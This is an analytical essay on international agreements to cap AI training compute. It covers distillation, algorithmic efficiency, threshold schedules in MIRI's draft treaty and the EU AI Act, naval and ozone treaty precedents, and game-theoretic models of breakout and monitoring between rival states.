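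A follower can also copy a finished model without knowing how it was built, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has complained about the practice, and that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods.

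Distillation could undermine a cap on training, because analysts usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, not the compute behind the larger model it learns from. A follower could therefore benefit from the leader's compute without counting it against its own allowance. But the leader can prevent this by keeping its best systems private, and a distilled model doesn't normally surpass the original, so distillation helps a follower approach the leader rather than overtake it.

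More efficient methods let more developers reach existing capabilities. Among large companies, the training compute needed for one modest test score fell by a factor of 50 in data from Mertens and colleagues. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The same improvements also help the leader. If methods become ten times more efficient, a state with 1 unit of compute can do what its rival once did with 10, but the rival can now do what would once have taken 100.

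So far, the forces that narrow the gap between Chinese and American models have roughly kept up with those that widen it. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. The shorter measured lag suggests that Chinese developers make up part of the difference by copying, though it may also reflect the fact that no single American laboratory has all of the country's chips. The American lead in compute was growing during this period, so the record can't show what would have happened under a freeze.

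### Whether a shortage of compute would slow automated research

Suppose a state runs a hundred times as many artificial researchers as it once had human ones, but has no more chips for experiments. If every idea needs its own experiment, progress doesn't speed up. If thinking can partly replace experiments, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each, it speeds up tenfold. The actual speedup is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

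People who expect a bottleneck point out that researchers can't recognise a good idea without testing it at scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some of the most important methods, such as training models to reason, might have seemed worthless when tried on 2019 models. More researchers would then produce more ideas, but under a fixed cap they couldn't test more of them at scale.

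Sceptics of the bottleneck reply that AI systems doing research might find improvements that need no extra compute, or choose their experiments far better than people do. Improvements to training data may also depend less on scale than improvements to network design, and Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. He still leans towards strong bottlenecks, and gives about a 15% chance of efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a year.

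If experiments are the bottleneck, the freeze slows both sides, and the leader's tenfold advantage in experiments gradually widens its lead. If they aren't, the freeze barely slows the leader, and the balance of power may depend on which state automates research first. The second case is worse for the follower and much worse for the treaty, because power could shift within months even if every chip stayed where inspectors had counted it.

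### Holding compute or slowing algorithms

An agreement can hold compute fixed and let algorithms improve as fast as the limited chips allow. Plan A instead limits algorithmic progress and lets compute grow, so that most AI progress comes from compute, which each government can count.

Plan A's approach has an advantage for the balance of power because its publication rule should leave fewer secret methods to distort the ratio, and each side can see the other's new data centres coming. But it leaves the world with far more chips than a freeze would. If compute grows a hundredfold and someone then finds a method a hundred times as efficient, a state that began with 10 units of compute has the equivalent of 100,000. Under a freeze, the same discovery would give it the equivalent of 1,000.

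A freeze on compute is easier to check because inspectors can count chips, and it slows research to the extent that experiments are the bottleneck. Its weakness is that all remaining progress comes from ideas, which inspectors cannot count. Hidden chips also become more dangerous each year as algorithms improve. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities could match a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks instead of two years. The parties could lower the cap to compensate, but they would first have to agree on how much efficiency had risen.

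For rivals that distrust each other, holding compute fixed looks like the safer basis for an agreement. It still works, at least for a while, if the rules on research fail, whereas a growing stock of chips makes every failure of those rules more damaging. Plan A would be the better choice if governments could confirm that laboratories publish what they find.

### A better method on modest hardware

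A more basic objection to limits on data centres is that researchers who can still work and exchange ideas freely may discover a learning method so efficient that a few ordinary computers could produce a superhuman AI. Human brains learn from far less text than language models do, so such a method may well exist. In that case, a cap on large data centres would only delay the danger.

One reply is that large algorithmic gains have mostly needed large scale. If the findings of Gundlach and colleagues hold, a small group would struggle both to find a method that produces such gains and to recognise it. Today's capabilities reach consumer hardware within a year, but this supports the objection less than it seems to, because small models often learn from the outputs of large ones. If a cap stops developers from training larger models, small models will eventually have no better models to learn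 from.

These replies are based on the present type of AI. Past gains from scaling language models can't rule out a method that works on another principle, which is what the objection is about. The objection is therefore a good argument for restricting research as well as chips. But if inspectors from both governments learned of an extremely efficient method and kept it from the public, either government could secretly run it on a few machines, and the other would have almost no way to tell.

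### Policing a ban on research

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans research towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. One example would be research on how to train a large model across many small, scattered groups of chips. The ban would not undo progress made before it began. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty took effect, models trained at the 10^24 limit would already be more capable, perhaps much more, than models trained with the same compute when they wrote.

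Monitoring chips would enforce only part of this. Large experiments would show up in supervised data centres, where inspectors could check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, but small experiments would not show up there. The treaty requires no approval for training below 10^22 FLOP, and the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18. A laboratory could run ten thousand experiments of that size with the compute of a single run at the threshold.

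For small experiments, governments would have to monitor people instead, using the draft's provisions for interviews and whistleblowers. This could work while the research depends on specialists with known names and employers. A state would find it hard to hide that hundreds of them had stopped publishing and moved to the same town. Automation would weaken this method, because AI systems doing the research would not confide in colleagues or report violations out of conscience. Inspectors would then need records of what each large group of AI agents was working on, which would reveal much more about the other side's affairs than a count of chips.

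The ban would also have to define which work it covers. Work that makes a medical model cheaper to run may make a general one cheaper too. A narrow ban would allow such gains, while a broad one would require officials to judge thousands of ordinary engineering projects.

### Measuring a shift under the cap

When methods spread within a few months and progress is steady, a fixed ratio of compute is a fair guide to the balance between states. The gap between leader and follower widens when copying takes longer, when progress accelerates, or when new methods work better at larger scale. It narrows when the follower improves its methods faster than the leader or learns from systems that the leader makes public.

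Negotiators could test for these changes directly. Each state could train a model every year with the same amount of compute and submit it to the same tests. The results would compare the two values of A without revealing how either state achieved them. The trials would have to cover at least two amounts of compute, because a method that saves little at 10^20 FLOP may save much more at 10^24. A state could still cheat by submitting a worse model than it is able to train.

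Records of research would be harder to fake. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A rapid rise in that share in one country but not the other might be the earliest warning that the balance of power could be about to shift, even if both countries had exactly the chips they were allowed.

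## Limits that change over time

If methods keep improving, a fixed limit on training compute permits more capable systems every year. Treaty drafters have three ways to let a limit change. They can schedule it to fall on set dates, give an institution the power to revise it, or add an escalator clause, which loosens the limit when a stated event occurs, usually a buildup by a rival.

### A training limit that falls every year

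Suppose that efficiency triples every year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years (10^24 ÷ 3^3) to hold capability constant. Lowering the limit is fairly simple inside monitored data centres, because inspectors apply the lower number to the same chips.

Unmonitored chips are the harder problem. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. At about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, these chips would take about four years to complete 10^24 FLOP, but only about 54 days to complete 3.7 × 10^22. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, which halves both times.

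| Years from the start | Training limit (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Cluster limit that would keep this at four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | 0.2 |

A fixed limit on unmonitored clusters therefore fails even if the parties lower the training limit on time. The cluster limit has to fall just as fast, and it soon reaches ordinary hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At a threefold yearly gain, the cluster limit would fall to the level of one such PC in about three and a half to four and a half years, and at a tenfold gain in about two years. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that if a single consumer graphics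 chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

Enforcement would start to fail well before then. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide it into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that satellites can see, while 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In the one study behind their estimate, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need nearly eight months to complete 10^24 FLOP today. If training efficiency tripled each year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in nine days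 after three years.

A schedule can also rest on a wrong forecast of progress. Suppose the limit falls threefold a year for three years. If efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year, the lowest estimate in the previous section, the largest legal run has only 15% of the effective compute that the parties meant to allow. If it grows tenfold a year, the largest legal run has 37 times the intended amount. If a ban on research stops progress altogether, the schedule still cuts the largest legal run 27-fold, although there are no efficiency gains to offset.

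A limit on training also does not cover everything that makes a system more capable. Without further training, a developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. The parties could limit large-scale use as well, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that better algorithms would weaken this limit too, because each new model would need less compute for the same result.

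### How the MIRI draft sets and revises its thresholds

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be preferable to limit capability directly, but nobody can measine what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. Nor does anyone know how much compute it would take to build superintelligence. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP because that is well below today's frontier and leaves some room for the progress expected in the one or two years before a treaty could take effect. The paper acknowledges that this is a gamble.

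Other proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten found outright bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a difference equal to about six years of threefold annual gains. Andrea Miotti proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and two years later he was the lead author of a plan that set it at 10^27. The later limit was a thousand times higher, even though algorithmic progress was a reason to lower it.

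Under the MIRI draft, a new Coalition Technical Body would keep the thresholds up to date. It could test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of compute could now achieve (Article XIII). Its Director-General would propose changes, which the United States and China could each veto (Article III). If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years, and amendments to its main text would need the consent of both governments (Article XIV).

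Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does make the written threshold hard to raise, but a fixed threshold gets looser as methods improve, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to veto each reduction. At a threefold yearly gain, an unchanged threshold would allow 27 times as much effective compute by the first review conference.

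The parties could reverse the default, so that the threshold falls every year unless both governments agree to hold it. A state that wanted a looser limit would then need its rival's consent. But a schedule based on a bad forecast would be just as hard to stop.

Discretion also exposes the body to capture. The two governments would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and either could refuse a second term, which gives the Director-General a reason not to offend either of them. Many of the people best able to judge AI progress also work for companies that the threshold would restrain. Participants in Schuett's (2025) *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

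### The dispute over 16 chips

After MIRI published the draft, one critic objected online that the cluster limit was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the critic thought 64 H100s would be safe. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, a cluster of that size would need about 50 years to match those runs.

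According to the reply, the proposed limit is 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the compute in the runs the critic had in mind, and this difference explains most of the disagreement. On the critic's assumptions about speed, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the tenfold allowance for better algorithms would run out in about two years. The critic's number suits a treaty that freezes AI at today's frontier, but not one that holds new training well below it.

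MIRI concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the limit might have to fall to 8, and the figures in the table above imply a limit of about 5 after one year. So the limit is probably already too low to enforce reliably, and within two or three years it could be too high to be effective.

Another commenter thought a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit as low as 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could reach in little more than a day. The draft's research ban is meant to keep the required compute from falling that far. Barnett, who helped write the draft, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

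### The European Union's threshold

Existing laws can show how readily officials revise a compute threshold. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption brings extra duties for the developer but does not prohibit the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

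The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, which does not need a new vote on the law itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time (Article 97). Article 51, as reproduced by DATUREX (2024), lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

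The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments were still urging an update in April 2026, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The EU amended the Act that July through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the threshold was still 10^25 in September.

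France and Germany had a reasonable case for raising the EU threshold. It is supposed to identify the most advanced models, so it can rise as developers use more compute. A treaty that holds capability constant instead needs its threshold to fall. The EU's experience is still discouraging for such a treaty. Officials had a simple procedure and wide agreement that the number was out of date, and the governments that pushed hardest wanted to help their own companies.

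### Majority decisions in the Montreal Protocol

The most successful precedent for tightening a treaty over time is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI draft, mentions it as a precedent.

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. In the original text, that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing and developed countries. An adjustment takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including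 those that voted against it, unless they leave the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's limits tightened quickly. The 1987 text would have halved industrial countries' use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. The treaty allows adjustments by vote, but the parties have made them by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have made holding out less useful.

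Two features of the Montreal Protocol would be difficult to copy for AI. The first is majority voting. In a council of only the United States and China, a majority means both members, so each would keep its veto. A larger council could outvote one of them, but neither is likely to accept that on a matter of military power. The second is that governments could tighten the CFC limits without fearing that a rival would use the change to threaten them, and industry was developing substitutes.

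Adding a new chemical to the Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty might likewise have a quick procedure for lowering an existing threshold and a slower one for extending the treaty to something new, such as the use of finished models. The slower procedure would reassure governments that a technical body could not expand their obligations without their consent, but the treaty would be slow to adapt if a new kind of AI made training compute less important.

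### Who gains from a lower threshold

Every revision of a limit can change one state's advantage over another. Suppose two states start with equally efficient methods and accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run. The first state's efficiency then triples every year, while the second's doubles. After three years, the limit falls to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to keep the first state's new models no more capable than before. The second state's largest legal run now has only 30% of the effective compute it had at the start (8 ÷ 27). The second state would have good reason to vote against the reduction, even if it wanted AI to stop advancing.

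Separate thresholds could correct this, but the leader would then have to let its rival do larger training runs. Each state would also want to appear less efficient than it was, since that would give it a higher limit.

Lowering the cluster limit also affects countries unequally. It does little harm to a country that keeps its chips in a few large data centres, and much more to one whose universities and small companies own many small clusters. If the two sides agree on a schedule at the start, they still face these conflicts, but they settle them once, before either knows exactly whom the later reductions will hurt.

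### The London escalator clauses

Britain worried about what France and Italy might build, because neither had accepted the 1930 London Naval Treaty's limits on smaller warships. Article 21 of the treaty let Britain, the United States or Japan exceed those limits if it judged that new construction by a country not bound by them materially affected its security. The country exceeding them had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

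Britain used the clause in July 1936, in the treaty's last months, to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have scrapped. Under the treaty's ratios, this entitled the United States to another 40,000 tons and Japan to about 28,000.

The next treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, set no limits on total tonnage but restricted the size and guns of each new ship. It dealt with Japan's absence in two ways:

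- Article 4 set a maximum of 14 inches for battleship guns, but this would rise to 16 inches if any member of the old Washington Treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937.
- Article 25 let a member exceed the limits on ships and guns if an outside power built a ship that broke them. The member had to give notice and consult the others for three months.

Japan refused the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the maximum rose to 16 inches in April 1937. The United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already started two ships designed for 14-inch guns and kept the smaller guns.

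In February 1938 the three members asked Japan to promise that it would not build battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan declined. Britain and the United States gave notice under Article 25 on 31 March. On 30 June the three members signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to be suspicious, but even the new limit was far below the size of the *Yamato*, which Japan had laid down in November 1937. It had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons.

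### Whether escalators make a treaty last

The London clauses kept the members together. Britain might not have accepted the 1930 limits without a way to respond to shipbuilding by France and Italy, and that treaty ran its full term. When Japan refused to join the 1936 treaty, the clauses let the members loosen the limit on battleships instead of leaving. The treaty's other restrictions, including a ban on new heavy cruisers, lasted until war broke out in 1939. But the clauses did nothing to restrain Japan, whose building mattered most in the Pacific.

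An escalator in an AI treaty could serve the same purpose if a third state built a large programme. But if the parties start far apart, proportionate increases would let a small threat to the weaker one permit a huge build-up by the stronger. Suppose A has 10 units of compute, B has 1, and an outside state builds 3. If B adds 2 units to match the newcomer, it triples its stock, so A may add 20. Equal increases would allow A only 2 more units, but would lower the ratio from 10:1 to 4:1, which A might refuse.

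The trigger for an escalator clause matters just as much. Article 21 let each government judge its own security needs, which made the clause easy to accept but also easy to abuse. In 1938 the members acted without proof of what Japan was building, because it had refused to tell them. Hidden data centres would create similar suspicions, and a government that wanted more compute could exaggerate them. An escalator would be harder to misuse if both parties had to confirm that an outside state was building, and if the extra allowance expired once that state stopped.

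The MIRI draft has no escalator clause, which would let parties exceed their limits to match a rival. If another state tries to build superintelligence, Article XII allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on its facilities. The draft rests on the view that superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it, so matching a rival would make no sense. It also makes leaving difficult, because a state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters (Article XV). A government that feared a shift in power more than AI itself would probably want an escalator clause before it signed. The clause would be safest if it could be triggered only by building outside the treaty. If it also covered suspected cheating by the other main party, either government could use an accusation to escape the limit while claiming to obey the treaty.

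## How long a freeze gives each side time to respond

A right to respond to cheating is of little use to a state that discovers the cheating too late. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, and the response window is the time the other side has to respond before it loses its position. Slow inspections could be enough for two rivals with a response window of a year, but with only a few weeks they would need almost constant surveillance.

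*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time each side has to respond when two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. That time shrinks throughout the pause. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about a year and a half.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The follower in Gan's model has two ways to advance. Its own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month, and copying closes a share δ of the gap *G* between it and the leader. If the leader halts and the follower carries on, the gap therefore shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month. Copying contributes less and less, because less remains to copy. The follower draws level after

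T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a

The ratio *u* compares what the follower gains by copying at the start with what it gains from its own research. Suppose the follower is six months behind, *u* is 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after T* = ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months, which is about twice the original lead. It closes roughly 70% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

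The 12 months are an assumption, however. Gan takes both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and uses them to calculate what share of the follower's initial progress must come from copying. Nobody has measured this share directly. The calculation gives about 80% for a six-month lead, and would give 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

The full model also assumes that better AI speeds up AI research and that each country's compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so at a given level of capability it doubles every year. The pause begins when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field.

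### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep an agreement to pause. Gan assumes that each government values survival at 1 and control over the outcome of the race at 4. If both pause or both race, they split the value of control equally. A catastrophe would reduce both values to zero. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

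A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the cheater.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

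Monitoring changes this by making a breakout a gamble. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If they discover it within the response window *w*, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing (1.0) beats waiting while the rival pulls ahead (0.6). The chance that inspectors miss the breakout is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

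e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires *m* × *w* to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, which Gan calls the breakout temptation. Dividing the temptation by the window gives the monitoring needed, which is about 0.032 findings a month for a 12-month window.

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 instead of 1.0), and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window at which the agreement can hold is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

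This is a low standard of security. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time to make cheating unattractive, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and impose a loss of about 5.2 on each side, more than three times what the agreement is worth. A defence ministry that judged the treaty by the chance of being overtaken, rather than by the rival's incentives, would probably advise against signing it.

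### Why the window shrinks

Both countries' data centres keep growing during the pause, so the later the country that is behind starts a secret programme, the more chips it can use to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Each side's payoff after paying for them | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
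| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower could overtake the leader in less than 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout then, but they would cost so much that both countries would rather race. A fixed standard for inspectors also fails, because a system that finds cheating within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12, when the follower could overtake the leader in 8.61 months.

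During Gan's pause, the gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same while each country's ability to break out grows. No shift in power is visible, unlike in Powell's account of war, so a government that watched only the gap would think itself safer than it was.

The exact month depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
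|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The planned 36-month pause effectively ends at month 31.8, because a follower that broke out later could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Compute growth matters about as much as the speed of response. Gan uses a doubling time of six months, but Epoch AI found that chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, so the window might shrink more slowly in practice.

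Shared safety research makes the pause safer but not a breakout. If the treaty requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the modeled risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game. Cooperation is then worth about 2.6 instead of 2.5, cheating is less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. They can tolerate a window as short as 5.44 months.

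### Near equals have less time

Gan's model suggests that a state has more time to respond to cheating when its rival is far behind than when the two are equal, because a rival that is far behind must catch up first, while an equal pulls ahead as soon as it cheats.

The table first covers a follower six months behind the leader, whose own research is stronger from one case to the next. The strength of that research is measured relative to the leader's speed at the same capability. The table then covers two countries with equal compute and capability.

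| Rival | Response window at the start (months) | Window after 24 months | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 13% of the leader's research speed | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 27% | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 42% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute | 4.4 | 1.2 | Never |
| Equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 1.7 | Never |
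| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

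If the two sides are equal, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead, so Gan instead defines the window by how large a lead must be to decide the contest. If six months' worth of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can hold at this monitoring cost, but if it takes 12 months' worth, an agreement can last about a year. Equality is stable in this model only when a small lead gives little advantage. The nuclear powers were in roughly that position, because a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either superpower destroy the other's submarines.

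The United States and China are more evenly matched than the leader and follower in Gan's main example. In that example, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If China has a tenth of American compute, the square-root rule puts its research speed at about 32% of the American speed. That falls between the table's second and third rows, where the agreement lasts between two and a half and eight months. An equal cap on compute would move the two countries further down the table as China caught up.

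A lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in compute. If the follower copies nothing, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead for the agreement to start when the two have equal compute, 7.3 months ahead when the follower has half as much, and 4.9 months ahead when it has a quarter. Negotiators who moved towards equal compute would therefore need a wider capability gap or better monitoring.

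A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond but also makes the follower more likely to cheat, so a treaty shouldn't necessarily preserve as large a lead as possible. A follower that expects to lose an open race has less to gain from the deal. If the leader would get 55% of the control in a contested race instead of 50%, the agreement fails after month 10.8, and at 60% it fails after month 2.9. Gan's model does not connect the lead's effect on response time with its effect on cheating, so it can't be used to work out which lead would be best.

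Another recent model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has two firms that can race or pause. Both lose everything in a disaster that becomes more likely as AI gets ahead of safety. In the cooperative outcome the paper examines, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and only then can the two pause together. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

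The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about how soon each side can see the other's progress. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can immediately observe its rival's progress and resume its own, so a cheater never gets far ahead. If firms can hide progress for a fixed time, restraint is harder to sustain, and longer delays make cheating more attractive. Equality therefore suits rivals that can detect cheating quickly, while rivals that detect it slowly need a gap in progress between them or a contest in which small leads don't matter. Aarne and Petrie apply a similar test to AI agreements. Other things being equal, they consider an agreement most stable when defecting first adds the least to a state's chance of winning the race.

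### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, and no evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The assumed catastrophe risks matter even more. The game uses 10% for a mutual pause and 40% for a race, but Gan's simulation gives 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race from the start. With the simulated figures, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather fall behind than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research makes the threat believable from month 6.1, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous than Gan assumes, the countries gain little from pausing and the agreement fails almost immediately.

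The main example also assumes that a follower's lead is decisive as soon as it passes the leader's frozen systems. But even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader did nothing for 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that beats the best human scientists, because it would restart with far more compute and finish in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, such as by crippling the leader with a cyberattack. For the leader's own breakout, Gan assumes a fixed window of 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may fail after month 12.4.

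The game also leaves out false alarms, which would make agreement harder, and repeated negotiations, which might make it easier because future deals would be possible. The only drawback of monitoring in the game is the resources it uses, but inspections can also weaken the inspected country by exposing its secrets. Even when cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that expect each other to cheat will both cheat.

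Gan's calendar should not guide a treaty's length. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it depends only on a follower's research speeding up as its compute grows. If the assumed time between automated engineering and superhuman science is doubled from 18 to 36 months, the last workable month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1.

### Freezing compute as well as research

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so a freeze on chips as well as research would stop it from shrinking. The freeze would have to cover chips in warehouses, because a cheater could install them quickly. Gan does not work out this case but finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Such a freeze could not stop methods from spreading, which matters more. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader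 lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

A freeze on chips would also make the end of the agreement less abrupt. Without one, if compute doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold during a three-year pause, and research at the same level of capability becomes eight times as fast. The leader in Gan's example therefore needs only 3.6 months after its restart to make progress that would otherwise have taken 18, so the power shift that the treaty had postponed would also take a fifth of the time.

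It is less clear whether this makes AI itself more dangerous. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety can still reduce the total risk if it starts early, because developers afterwards spend less time at each dangerous level. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The result for early pauses assumes that faster progress is not disproportionately dangerous. Either way, a very fast restart is bad for rivals that fear each other, because neither would have long to notice that it was losing.

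### Plan A's data centres abroad

Plan A, from *AI 2040*, instead lets compute grow during a pause of about five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Compute would grow roughly 1.3- to 2-fold a year, rather than the fourfold Gan assumes, so the response window would shrink more slowly. But the two countries would also be much closer to equal by 2040, which would shorten the window.

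Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the final burst of AI progress about five times faster. Forethought calculates that, at that rate, the hundredfold increase expected by 2033 would compress a year of progress into about two weeks. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks. A cheater would also have published methods to use, because the scenario requires publication even of methods that governments then forbid companies to use.

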